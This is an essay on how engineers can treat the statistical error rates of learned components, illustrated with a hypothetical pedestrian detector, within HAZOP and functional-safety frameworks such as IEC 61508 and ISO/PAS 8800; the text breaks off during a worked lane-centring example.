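# Statistical error rates and discrete deviations in the hazard analysis of learned components

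## What does a HAZOP assume about a deviation?

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured review in which a team goes through a design piece by piece and looks for deviations, which are ways the finished system could depart from what its designers intended. For each deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences, and the safeguards that already exist. The method comes from the chemical industry. In 1963, Imperial Chemical Industries was planning a phenol plant, and three of its people spent about four months reviewing the plans, three days a week. They first asked what the alternatives to the design were, and later asked how it might deviate, which is the question HAZOP teams still ask. The Institution of Chemical Engineers describes the method as accepted standard practice worldwide. Process-safety researchers Pasman and Rogers call it the most important tool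 for identifying process risks, though one that takes a lot of effort.

Engineers have since applied the method to railways, medical devices and software. Some of the systems they might now want to study contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as explicit rules. A learned component gives a wrong output on some share of its inputs, often with no identifiable defect to repair. It is not obvious where this error rate belongs in a HAZOP table, or whether it belongs there at all. The answer depends on what engineers assume about the table's entries.

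### The procedure

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the current edition of IEC 61882, the international standard for the method.

The team first divides the system into nodes, which the standard calls parts. In a chemical plant a node is usually a pipe or a vessel, but it can also be a step in a procedure or a signal in a control system. Above all, the team must be able to say adequately what each node is for. Nodes should be small if the system is complex or dangerous, but they can be larger in a simple system, which makes the study quicker.

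Someone then states the design intent of the node, which IEC defines as the behaviour, or range of behaviour, that the designer wants or specifies so that the item meets its requirements. According to the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), the process designer stands at the diagram and explains the pipe's purpose, operating conditions, instruments and protective systems to the team. The team has roughly five to eight people, with a chairperson from outside the operating company and at least one member with the authority to approve expensive changes.

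The team now searches for deviations, or departures from the design intent. It combines a short list of prompts, called guidewords, with the parameters of the node, such as flow, pressure or temperature. *Understanding HAZOP Deviations*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, gives the rule as guideword + parameter = deviation. The standard set has seven guidewords. The examples in the last column are for a cooling-water line.

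| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No flow |
| More | Quantitative increase | Flow too high |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Flow too low |
| As well as | The intent happens, with something added | Oil in the water |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Water arrives without its corrosion inhibitor |
| Reverse | The opposite of the intent happens | Backflow |
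| Other than | Something else happens instead | A different liquid in the line |

IEC also gives four guidewords for timing and order ("early", "late", "before" and "after"), and a team may add its own as long as it does so before the examination starts. Guidewords and parameters together form a grid, and some cells stay empty because the combination, such as "no temperature", is meaningless. Other combinations have a meaning that is less obvious. For "as well as flow", Primatech suggests asking what else could happen in the pipe while the liquid flows, and one answer is that the liquid might react and block it.

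Each credible deviation gets a row in the table, with columns for causes, consequences, safeguards and actions. A safeguard is a measure that prevents a cause, detects the deviation or limits its consequence. In the New South Wales Department of Planning's flowchart for the discussion, the team asks whether the deviation is possible, whether it is hazardous or hinders efficient operation, and whether the operator would know about it. The team then asks what change would prevent the deviation, make it less likely or protect against its consequences, and whether that change is likely to be worth the cost. A named person takes on the action and the team moves to the next deviation. Hard problems go to a specialist after the meeting, because the meeting is mainly for finding problems and only secondarily for solving them.

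Practitioners do mix up the columns. Primatech gives the example of a check valve (a valve that lets liquid through in only one direction) that a mechanic fits backwards. In a study of the maintenance procedure, the backwards valve is a deviation caused by poor maintenance, but in a study of the pipe, it is the cause of the deviation "no flow". So the column an event belongs in depends on which node the team is studying.

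### One row in full

The failure of a cooling line at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, is an example of a deviation in a conventional HAZOP row. The company made a fuel additive in a 2,450-gallon batch reactor cooled by water in an outer jacket. On December 19, 2007, the operator could not get the water to flow, and the reactor exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reports that the explosion killed four people and injured 32.

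*T2 Laboratories Explosion* (Willey, Cutlip and Fogler, 2021) turns the accident into a student exercise. Its HAZOP table has a row for "less/no" flow of cooling water to the jacket, and students fill in the rest of that row. Most of the entries below come from published accounts of the accident. The wording of the design intent and all of the actions only illustrate what a team might have written.

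| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Cooling-water line to the reactor jacket |
| Design intent | Deliver enough water to hold the reactor at its production temperature |
| Deviation | No + flow = no flow |
| Causes | (1) Blockage in the supply piping; (2) valve failure |
| Consequences | Temperature climbs; a second, faster reaction starts; hydrogen builds up; the reactor bursts |
| Safeguards | Pressure control valve on the hydrogen vent; rupture disk that breaks at 400 psig and opens a 4-inch relief line |
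| Actions | Inspect and flush the supply piping; fit a second valve in parallel; add a low-flow alarm; add a backup water supply; recalculate the size of the relief line |

The two causes come from EHS Today's *CSB*, a trade-press report on the Board's draft findings. According to the same article, the second reaction began at about 390°F, only slightly above the normal production temperature, and the explosion came about ten minutes after the first report of a cooling problem. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) compares the blast to 1,400 pounds of TNT.

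A team at T2 might still have got the consequences cell wrong, because a HAZOP draws out only what the people in the room know or can imagine. Willey and colleagues describe the second reaction as previously unknown, and the Board's lead investigator said that T2 had failed to recognise the hazard despite several near-misses.

### What the row takes for granted

Four things have to hold for this row to be useful.

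A deviation needs a reference, so a HAZOP team starts from a stated design intent and does not have to invent one. "No flow" counts as a deviation because somebody decided beforehand that water should flow. The 2001 edition of the standard defined a deviation as a "departure from the design intent". IEC's marked-up version shows that this entry was removed from the definitions in 2016, but the design intent is still the baseline for the whole examination. The study leader should make sure that the baseline is accurate and correct, but formally verifying it is outside the scope of the study.

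A HAZOP assumes that a deviation is either present or absent. The flowchart from the New South Wales Department of Planning has a box that reads "Is MORE FLOW possible?", with yes and no as the only exits. Flow is a continuous quantity, so the team has to set a threshold. The flow at any given moment is then on one side or the other, and a flow meter can show which. This fits Pasman and Rogers' description of HAZOP as a search through deviations in observables. Gradual failures fit the assumption less neatly, but they can still be included. IEC asks teams to consider corrosion and decay, and "less" can cover a pipe that slowly clogs, provided that somebody specifies how much less is too little.

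HAZOP assumes that the causes of a deviation can be listed and acted on separately. For example, flushing a blocked pipe does nothing for a failed valve. The causes listed can be random, like a part wearing out, or systematic, like a design mistake. The New South Wales Department of Planning says this search for causes distinguishes HAZOP from failure modes and effects analysis, which takes each equipment failure as given and works forward from it. The assumption matters most for prevention, because a team has to know a cause to remove it. A deviation can be detected without that knowledge, as in the department's worked example of an invented refinery. The team lists several causes for an overheated furnace, including a failed temperature controller and a partly blocked heat exchanger. It then recommends one temperature sensor that shuts off the gas whatever the cause.

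Each safeguard is meant to interrupt a named path. At T2, the loss of water let the reactor heat up, the heat started a second reaction, and the pressure from that reaction burst the vessel. A low-flow alarm would act near the start of that path, and the rupture disk acts near the end. The disk did break, but Willey and colleagues explain that the reactor was by then making hydrogen far faster than the relief line could vent it. The safeguard was on the right path but was too small, which an engineer can check for once the path is written down.

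In a more successful case from the refinery example, the team worries about the loss of cooling water to a condenser and proposes a backup water supply, a temperature sensor on the vent and a new layout for the water lines. After a more detailed analysis, the analysts keep the sensor and the new layout but drop the backup supply as unjustified. They can make that choice because they can identify what each measure does and which event it addresses.

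### Where frequency comes in

A HAZOP can still take into account how often things happen. Bagajewicz, in *HAZOP Studies*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Oklahoma, writes that the method "Does not address Risk (probability can be high or very low)". That seems right about how deviations get onto the list, since "no flow" gets a row whether the water fails weekly or once a century. But it is too strong as a description of what teams do next. The New South Wales Department of Planning has them record a deviation as a problem in the minutes when its consequences and likelihood together warrant action. Teams judge this from experience for lesser risks and may calculate it for major ones.

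Many teams use a risk matrix for the ranking, which is a grid with bands of frequency along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. A catastrophic outcome that the team expects once in fifty years might rate as "serious", and the same outcome once in ten years as "high". The team uses the ratings to decide which rows of the HAZOP worksheet need more work.

Rows that look bad enough may go on to layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which takes one cause and one consequence at a time and puts rough numbers on the path between them. The analyst estimates how often the initiating event happens. Each protective layer then gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when something calls upon it. The rest is multiplication:

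accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

where each PFD is one layer's probability of failure on demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cooling water fails once in ten years (0.1 per year), that the alarm and the operator together fail one time in ten, and that an adequate relief system fails one time in a hundred. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in ten thousand years, as long as the layers fail independently of one another. If the company tolerates only one such accident in a hundred thousand years, it needs another layer that fails no more than one time in ten. In the T2 exercise, Willey and colleagues enter cooling-water failure as the initiating event and the rupture disk as the only existing layer, and they ask students to propose more layers if the risk comes out unacceptable.

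Process engineers are thus used to probabilities, and an analyst who assigns a relief system a failure probability of 0.01 has already accepted that it will sometimes fail. The difficulty with learned models therefore can't simply be that they have error rates. But by the time an analyst multiplies probabilities in LOPA, the HAZOP team has usually identified the event that starts the accident and the equipment that is supposed to stop it.

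### A detector that misses 2% of frames

A hypothetical car with automatic emergency braking has a front camera that sends frames to a pedestrian detector. The detector is a learned component that its developers trained on a large collection of labelled street images. For each frame, it reports whether a pedestrian is present and where, and the braking system acts on these reports.

The detector can be wrong in two ways. In a false negative, it misses a pedestrian who is there, and the car may fail to brake. In a false positive, it reports a pedestrian who is not there, and the car may brake hard unnecessarily, which can endanger the driver behind. On a large set of test frames, the developers found that the detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of the frames where one is present. This rate is per frame, not per pedestrian or per journey, and the danger to a pedestrian also depends on whether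 the misses are isolated or in consecutive frames.

Nothing in this car is broken. The lens is clean, the computer runs the code correctly, and the model is the one that the developers tested and approved. A HAZOP team examining the detector can write "report every pedestrian in view" as the design intent and apply the first guideword on its list to get the deviation "no detection". The team then has to list the causes of that deviation.

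The cooling row starts from an event that an engineer can find and trace to a pipe or a valve. The detector's 2% miss rate is present from the first day, and the component still works as well as it did when its developers approved it. Often nobody can explain why it missed one frame and caught the next. It is unclear whether the deviation is the single miss, the miss rate or neither, and what a team could then write in the other columns.

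## What does it mean for a learned model to err at a rate?

The developers measured the pedestrian detector's 2% miss rate on their test frames. That rate applies on the road only if the detector encounters the same kinds of frames there, in the same proportions.

An operational profile states those proportions. It is the probability distribution of the inputs that a component meets in use. Given a profile, the error rate is the combined probability of all the inputs on which the model's output is wrong:

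error rate = Σ p(x) × w(x)

The sum is over every possible input x. The profile gives p(x), the probability that the next input is x. The other factor, w(x), is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. For misses, the sum covers only frames with a pedestrian in them, and for false positives it covers only frames without one. Combining the two rates into an overall figure therefore requires knowing how often pedestrians appear.

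### Where the chance comes from

This formula doesn't require the detector to behave randomly. Its developers freeze the network after training, so it usually returns the same output for the same frame, including the same errors. Small differences in how chips order their arithmetic can occasionally change the output in a borderline case. The randomness comes from the traffic, weather and light, which determine the frames that reach the camera.

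The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an unchanged reprint of TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. It likewise states that AI models are often deterministic, but that their outputs seem probabilistic in a complex environment. Engineers therefore describe the models' performance with statistics.

Some models' outputs are partly random. A model that generates text, for example, often picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. For such a model, w(x) is the probability of a wrong output for input x, instead of 0 or 1, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

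Two components can then have the same error rate and behave very differently. Suppose a fixed detector misses 2% of frames, while a sampling model errs on 2% of its runs regardless of the input. If an engineer runs each component three times on every input, and the sampling model's runs are independent, the sampling model errs all three times on only 8 inputs in a million. The fixed detector errs all three times on 2% of inputs, because it repeats its first answer.

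Chance also enters during training. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that training is a statistical procedure, so the parameters it produces are random values with some spread. Another sample of street images would have produced a slightly different detector that missed slightly different frames. Once the car is on sale, however, the parameters are fixed. Every car of that model carries the same network, so if the detector misses a frame in one car, it would miss the same frame in all of them. Brake hoses, by contrast, wear out at different times in different cars.

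### The same detector at 2.0% and at 5.6%

The detector's 2% is an average over different conditions. Suppose it misses a pedestrian in 0.5% of frames by day, 2% at dusk and 12.5% at night. The table gives the overall rate for two operational profiles. All shares are shares of frames that contain a pedestrian.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share in first profile | Contribution | Share in second profile | Contribution |
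|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Dusk | 2% | 20% | 0.40% | 20% | 0.40% |
| Night | 12.5% | 10% | 1.25% | 40% | 5.00% |
| All | | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 5.6% |

The first profile might belong to commuters in summer and the second to a delivery firm in winter. The error rate almost triples from the first to the second, although the model and its performance in each condition are unchanged. A mechanic who inspected the delivery firm's cars to explain the higher rate would find no fault in them.

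Even in the first profile, night frames make up a tenth of the total but more than 60% of the misses. The headline figure of 2% matches the detector's performance at dusk but is badly wrong for both day and night.

Developers may also have good reasons to build test sets that don't match the mix of conditions on the road. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it is appropriate to over-represent rare events with severe consequences in the data, so that their frequency reflects their risk. A team that followed this advice and tested the detector on equal numbers of day, dusk and night frames would measure a miss rate of 5.0%. The test would be sensible, but neither group of drivers would experience that rate.

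An error rate is therefore incomplete without a profile, much as a fuel consumption figure is incomplete without a speed. The same text says that engineers can calculate a statistical confidence interval for the maximum error under a given input distribution, but that they get no hard upper bound, and that the statistics rely on test data sufficiently similar to the data in use. A difference between the two is a distribution shift. The text calls a shift in the inputs "data drift" and lists seasonal change and sensor replacement as possible causes.

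One response is to report an error rate for each condition and let the user supply how often each condition occurs. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, suggests something close to this for neural networks that don't change after training. Analysts would divide the inputs into bands, such as sensor readings of 70–72, 72–75 and above 75, and estimate a failure probability for each band for use in a conventional risk model. The paper reports no results for this method, and the numerical cells in its example table are empty.

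Reporting by condition would help the delivery firm, but the rate for each condition is itself an average. The 12.5% at night could come from a rate of 5% on lit streets, which supply 70% of the night frames, and 30% on unlit ones. The unlit streets could be split again by rain, clothing or distance. If an analyst could continue down to individual frames, no rates would be left, because a fixed detector either misses a given frame or does not. The 2% applies only to a group of frames, which somebody has to choose.

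### Errors without a defect

Not every miss results from poor work by the developers. Braband, of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, give a small example.

A system sorts objects into two classes, "left" and "right", by a single measured number. In each class the number follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The system calls an object "left" if its number is at or below a cut z, and "right" if it is above. Two errors are possible:

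probability of calling a left object "right": α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)

probability of calling a right object "left": β = Φ((z − m_R) / σ_R)

Here m is the mean of a class, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

Braband and Schäbe do not specify the values. Suppose the means are 0 and 4, both standard deviations are 1, and the cut is at 2. The cut is then two standard deviations from each mean, so both error probabilities are 1 − Φ(2), or about 2.3%.

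For a very crude pedestrian detector, the measured number could be how strongly a frame resembles one with a pedestrian. Frames without a pedestrian would centre on 0 and frames with one on 4. With the cut at 2, the detector would miss 2.3% of the frames with pedestrians and raise a false alarm in 2.3% of the others. Lowering the cut to 1 would reduce misses to 0.13% but increase false alarms to about 16%. As long as the two kinds of frame are equally common, no other cut or rule based on the same number produces fewer errors in total than the cut at 2.

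An inspector could go through this detector line by line without finding a mistake. The curves overlap, so a frame that measures 2.3 may belong to either class, and any rule will misclassify some of these frames. Making fewer errors requires a better measurement. If a new camera halved both spreads, the cut would be four spreads from each mean and the error probability would fall to about 3 in 100,000.

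It is much harder to say how much of a real detector's 2% arises this way. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that everyone knows the true distributions, which nobody does for street images. They also list ways in which a model can be wrong through somebody's fault, and illustrate them with four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. A straight line fits all four equally well according to the usual statistics, but plotting the data shows that it suits only the first. In the second the points follow a curve, in the third a single outlier tilts the line, and in the fourth one distant point alone determines the slope. Braband and Schäbe write that the model may have systematic flaws if developers can't rule out such problems.

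There is also reason to doubt that overlap explains most misses, because a person who looks at a missed frame will sometimes see the pedestrian immediately. In that case the image contained the necessary information and the network failed to use it. A better network might have detected the pedestrian with the same camera, even if nobody can name the flaw in the present one. The detector's 2% probably includes both frames that no model could get right and frames that a different model would get right, in unknown proportions.

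### Random or systematic?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose correct operation keeps people safe. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, and *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) quotes both definitions. A random hardware failure "occurs at a random point in time" and results from one or more mechanisms by which hardware degrades. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a certain cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, process, operations, documentation or similar factors.

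The label matters because engineers treat random and systematic failures differently. They give random hardware failures a rate and put it into the safety calculation. For systematic failures, the standards prescribe measures such as reviews, testing and quality management, which are meant to make these failures rare enough to leave out of the calculation. According to Schäbe, nobody has described systematic failures with probabilistic models because nobody knows how. The detector's 2% miss rate is therefore an input to the calculation if the misses are random failures, but it looks like evidence that the prescribed measures have not worked if they are systematic.

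Neither definition fits the detector well. Nothing in it has degraded, so its misses can't strictly be random hardware failures. The definition of a systematic failure fits better, since the misses result from how the developers built the detector. But under that definition, a failure also has "a certain cause" that a modification eliminates. The developers can add the missed frames to the training data and retrain, and the new network may well catch them, but it may also miss others that the old one caught. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers also cannot test the effect of each addition to the training data separately, and data they add to reduce one risk affects the measures they have already taken against others.

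Braband and Schäbe classify the errors of a learned model as random failures. They argue that machine-learning models are statistical, so their decisions have a failure probability, as all statistical decisions do. Engineers normally treat software as deterministic and assume that it can only fail systematically, but a learned model can also contribute random dangerous failures. IEC 61508 demands predictable systems, and Braband and Schäbe think a learned model can meet this demand if its behaviour is statistically predictable. Its errors should then count towards the standard's existing allowance for random dangerous failures.

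They show how this would work with numbers. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten, a probability of 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this budget to the hardware and half to the model:

0.1 = 0.05 (hardware) + 0.05 (model)

The model's half then has to cover two things. One is α, the probability of the dangerous error. The other is the risk that the developers have misjudged α, since they have to estimate the means and spreads from samples. Braband and Schäbe replace these estimates with pessimistic bounds, and they add 2γ for the possibility that the true values lie beyond the bounds:

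0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

The crude detector from the previous example, with its error probability of 2.3%, would just fit under the 2.5% for α, with little margin for error in the estimates. The SIL 4 limit is 0.0001, a thousand times stricter. If the developers divided it in the same proportions, the means of the two classes would have to be about eight spreads apart instead of four. These limits are also probabilities per demand on the brakes, not per camera frame.

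The proposal is attractive because it openly includes a failure probability in the calculation. Process engineers who accept a relief system with a failure probability of 0.01 would recognise the approach. But it works only if someone can establish α for a real model, a problem Braband and Schäbe don't claim to have solved. They end by challenging other researchers to say under which assumptions anyone could make an acceptable safety argument for a classifier, given some points in a plane that belong to two classes and no knowledge of the process that generated them. If there are no such assumptions, they write, at least some kinds of AI algorithm have no place in safety-related applications.

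The opposing view is that the detector's misses are systematic failures with random triggers. Training determines which frames the detector will fail on, just as a programming mistake determines which inputs a program will fail on. Only the timing of the failures is random, because it depends on when traffic next produces one of those frames.

Schäbe describes this mechanism, though only for hardware. In one version, a system contains an error from the start, such as an inability to withstand a temperature within its specified range. The system fails, without any aging, when the weather reaches that temperature, and because the weather is random, so is the time of the failure. In a second version, a design mistake leaves a part too weak, and fatigue eventually breaks it. The mistake allows a random failure that a stronger part would not have had. Schäbe calls both failures systematic, and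 says they are deterministic only in the sense that an engineer can point to one well-defined cause.

The comparison with the detector fits less well on that last condition. The engineer in the temperature case can name the weakness and order a better component. For an ordinary missed frame, the developers may be able to say only that training produced a network that misses it. This is a cause of a sort, but it applies equally to every miss, and nobody can use it to decide what to change. The causes column of a HAZOP table is the place for the separate question of whether more specific causes exist, such as low sun or an unusual coat.

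Software engineers had a version of this argument long before learned components became common, because ordinary programs also fail deterministically on inputs that arrive unpredictably. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini treated software reliability as a matter of probability, but argued that the available methods usually could not demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that the most critical systems need. Ladkin writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers can't analyse. He says statistical evaluation could in theory fill the gap, but remains controversial for safety-related software.

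The older debate applies only partly to learned models. An ordinary program's failure rate mostly expresses ignorance about undiscovered bugs. Programmers usually remove the bugs they find, and nobody would leave a known bug in a braking system just because it affects only 2% of inputs. The detector's developers, however, have a folder of frames in which it misses pedestrians. They release it anyway because they cannot remove the misses one at a time and the alternative may be a car with no pedestrian detection.

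Both sides can accept that the network is fixed, that the frames arrive at random, and that a long drive under a stable profile will produce misses at a steady average rate. They disagree about what engineers may do with that rate. Braband and Schäbe are right that leaving a known 2% miss rate out of the calculation would be absurd. The opposing view is right that the misses come from the design, so better data or another architecture might reduce them, and a team that classifies them as random failures might stop looking for such improvements. I don't expect the definitions to settle this, since they were written with neither case in mind.

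### When a probability stops being transferable

A practical test is whether a rate measured in one place still holds in another. Engineers face the same problem with hardware when they apply failure rates from handbooks or laboratory tests to equipment in the field, often on little more than engineering judgement. Schäbe distinguishes two ways this can go wrong.

In the milder case, the new conditions only change the probability. A mechanical part under a heavier load than in the laboratory, for example, still has a failure rate, but a different one. In the more serious case, a single strong influence makes the old probability meaningless. Schäbe's example is electronic equipment near a railway's high-voltage supply. If the equipment can't withstand that voltage and nothing separates the two, it fails instantly, and its laboratory failure rate is irrelevant. A hacker is another example,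 because deliberate attacks don't follow a distribution.

Both cases have close equivalents for the detector, although Schäbe does not discuss learned components in that paper. The move from summer commuters to winter deliveries is the milder case. The miss rate rises from 2.0% to 5.6%, and the developers can calculate this in advance from the new mix of day, dusk and night and the miss rate for each, provided those three rates do not change. If winter nights also bring snow, which the test frames did not contain, the night rate may no longer be 12.5%, and the developers have to measure again.

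The more serious kind would be an input designed to defeat the detector. The Bureau of Indian Standards text reports that researchers have changed the outputs of image-recognition models by putting stickers on physical objects. Suppose someone makes a sticker pattern that reliably hides its wearer from this detector. The probability of a miss is then close to 1 while that person is in view, and we cannot estimate how often this will happen from a 2% rate measured on test frames without stickers. A replacement camera that shifts every colour could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

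Arguing about labels is less useful than asking whether the people who quote a rate have specified the conditions under which it holds. Rates for random hardware failures need such conditions too, but those are much easier to specify. Engineers can usually list the few quantities that affect a hose or a relay, such as temperature and load, whereas almost anything that can appear in a street can affect a pedestrian detector.

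### How current standards classify model errors

Standards committees have not adopted a single answer. The Bureau of Indian Standards text, TR 5469, repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure and mostly treats machine learning as a reason to do more to guard against such failures. It calls for engineers to extend the existing catalogue of measures against them, and it describes the need for extra assurance against them as inevitable for safety functions with AI. Random hardware failure keeps its usual meaning, as when a chip fault corrupts one of the numbers in a network.

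Other passages in TR 5469 point in the opposite direction. They state that complex and incompletely defined environments create "a new type of uncertainty" that current functional safety assessments don't cover. They describe extending the statistical assumptions behind random hardware failures to the operating environment as relatively novel but relevant to AI. TR 5469 then gives a typical two-step approach to assessment, which is to analyse the model and treat it as a normal mathematical model that behaves probabilistically. Braband and Schäbe give the same two steps in almost the same words, but between them they add a third, taking part of the budget for random failures. Because TR 5469 does not include this step, engineers who follow its approach may describe model errors with probabilities, but the two steps don't specify whether those errors count against the budget for random failures.

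As a technical report, TR 5469 contains guidance and no requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts and other outsiders may not care much about the distinction. Its successor is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* series TS 22440. The first part, which the committee registered as a project in May 2024, has the subtitle "Requirements". The second part will give guidance on terminology, risk factors and methods, and the third will give examples. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

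Guidance from the IET, a professional body for engineers, leans towards treating at least some model errors as systematic, with a section called "Avoiding systematic errors due to data". The term naturally fits errors caused by wrongly labelled images or a training set without night scenes, but it less obviously fits a frame that the detector misses despite good data.

The car industry has gone furthest towards a separate category. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) (ISO/PAS 8800) covers AI in production vehicles. Its scope, as reproduced by the British standards body BSI, lists three sources of risk: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. On a plain reading, a corrupted memory cell in the detector's computer is a random hardware error, a mistake in the program that resizes the images is a systematic error, and an ordinary miss at dusk is an output insufficiency.

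This division follows an older one between two car standards. ISO handles malfunctions by extending ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It handles functional insufficiencies, where a system works as designed but does not perform well enough for the situation, by extending ISO 21448. It also adds a causal model of these insufficiencies, which developers use to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce the risk.

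For the pedestrian detector, this seems better than forcing the misses into either of the IEC 61508 categories, because a component can then count as dangerous without being broken, and no one has to assume that a network wears out. It is less helpful to a HAZOP team, because ISO places hazard analysis outside the scope of the document and leaves it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who still have to decide what to write in the deviation column.

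## Can single wrong outputs be treated as deviations?

The simplest way to fill the deviation column is to give each kind of wrong output its own row. A missed pedestrian is one deviation and a phantom pedestrian is another, just as "no flow" and "more flow" are separate rows for a pipe. Molloy and McDermid (2022) developed this idea for the cameras and radars of automated vehicles in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*.

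Molloy and McDermid, of the University of York, knew of no established hazard analysis for complete perception systems built on machine learning. Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), an existing version of HAZOP for computer systems, implicitly assumes that the data flowing between the parts of a system are simple, such as single numbers, but camera images are much richer. Molloy and McDermid therefore returned to the original HAZOP guidewords and asked what each could mean for a system that interprets a scene.

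### Guidewords for a detector

The middle column below paraphrases their interpretations. The last column applies them to the invented pedestrian detector.

| Guideword | Interpretation | Possible deviation of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant element of the scene | Misses the only pedestrian in view |
| More | Identifies more elements than are relevant | Reports reflections in a shop window as extra pedestrians |
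| Less | Identifies fewer elements than are relevant | Reports two people in a group of five |
| As well as | Identifies something that is not there | Reports a shadow as a pedestrian |
| Part of | Fails to identify something that is there | Reports an adult but not the child alongside |
| Other than | Puts something in the wrong class | Reports a lamp post as the pedestrian standing next to it |
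| Reverse | Flips the sign of a value, such as a direction of movement | None, because the detector does not report movement |
| Early | Identifies something earlier than safety requires | Reports someone so far away that the car brakes for no reason |
| Late | Identifies something later than safety requires | First reports a pedestrian when the car can no longer stop |
| Intermittent | Identifies something in some images but not in others, or keeps changing its class | Finds, loses and finds the same pedestrian again |

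Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the standard set because of known malfunctions in real perception systems. They dropped "before" and "after" because they were interested in how the system represents the scene, not the order in which it detected things.

Several rows overlap. A team could put one missed child under "no", "less" or "part of", and the choice would make no difference. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge this and suggest that experience may eventually reduce the list to false positives and false negatives, although "more" and "less" could still be useful for errors in counting. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) already uses such a short list in a fault tree (a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes) for a system with a learned sign detector. In this tree, the detector can malfunction only by confirming a sign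 that is not there or by failing to confirm one that is. The tree is this simple because the analysis assumes a working camera, uncorrupted images in the right order, and no other objects that look like the sign.

Other teams have chosen or adapted guidewords differently. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes an approach with the perception guidewords "no", "non-existent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small", and notes that engineers have little guidance on how to adapt guidewords to autonomous driving. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD but widens its guideword "value", which originally meant that data had the wrong value, to include misinterpreted sensor data. A short list of guidewords saves meeting time, but a team that used only false positives and false negatives would not be prompted to consider late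 or flickering detections.

### Which wrong outputs are dangerous?

Molloy and McDermid divide a vehicle's work into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. The first two produce a "world model", the system's picture of its surroundings, and the decision step has to treat this model as true because it has nothing to check it against. A hazardous internal system state arises when the system's model of its environment, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. Small differences don't count, because every such model is slightly out of date and only approximately right.

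A wrong output is therefore not automatically hazardous. In one of their examples, a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which they consider unlikely to be dangerous because the truck would vanish as the car drove on. Another Tesla took the moon for an amber traffic light. That could be dangerous if the car slowed down, because drivers behind would not expect it to brake. In a third example, a system missed several people at a crossing but detected the one most exposed to the traffic, so its behaviour was arguably still safe.

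This distinction matters for the detector that misses 2% of frames. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames per second and each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds. The detector then misses an average of two frames out of 100 per pedestrian. If these misses are scattered, most pedestrians will disappear for a twentieth of a second now and then, and the braking system can use the neighbouring frames. But the error rate would also be 2% if the detector found 49 pedestrians in every frame and never found the fiftieth. A HAZOP team would record the first pattern as "intermittent" and the second as "no", in separate rows with very different consequences, even though the error rate is the same.

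A single frame is therefore probably too small a unit for a deviation. *The missing link* (2021) defines a "hazardous misperception pattern", which combines a driving scenario in which the vehicle could cause harm with a sequence of errors that could lead to that harm. For example, a car waiting to turn left might fail to detect an oncoming vehicle in several frames and turn as if the road were clear. For the pedestrian detector, a team could write "misses the pedestrian in enough consecutive frames to delay braking". Someone has to specify how many frames are enough, just as teams already have to set a threshold for low flow in a pipe.

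A flow meter can show that the water in the pipe has stopped, but nothing inside the detector shows that it has just missed someone. The developers can identify misses in their test frames only because people have labelled the pedestrians in them.

### One row from guideword to consequence

The method starts from a list of hazards for the whole vehicle, which engineers have to draw up beforehand. For that step, Molloy and McDermid refer to York's separate guidance on complete autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, now in a version by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (July 2026). The team using the method then describes a specific driving task, including the type of road, the goal, the conditions that must hold at the start, and what success and failure would look like.

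Molloy and McDermid's main camera example is automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The system has to recognise the drivable area and the lane markings, estimate the car's position and orientation, and measure the lane's curvature at the car and further ahead. They apply a selection of guidewords to each of these six parameters and get 26 deviations. The row for "less" and lane markings is roughly as follows.

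| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automated lane centring |
| Parameter | Lane marking recognition |
| Deviation | Less: the system recognises fewer lane markings than there are |
| Hazard | The car may follow a path that does not match its lane |
| Consequence on a motorway | The car may drive across traffic lanes and collide with something |
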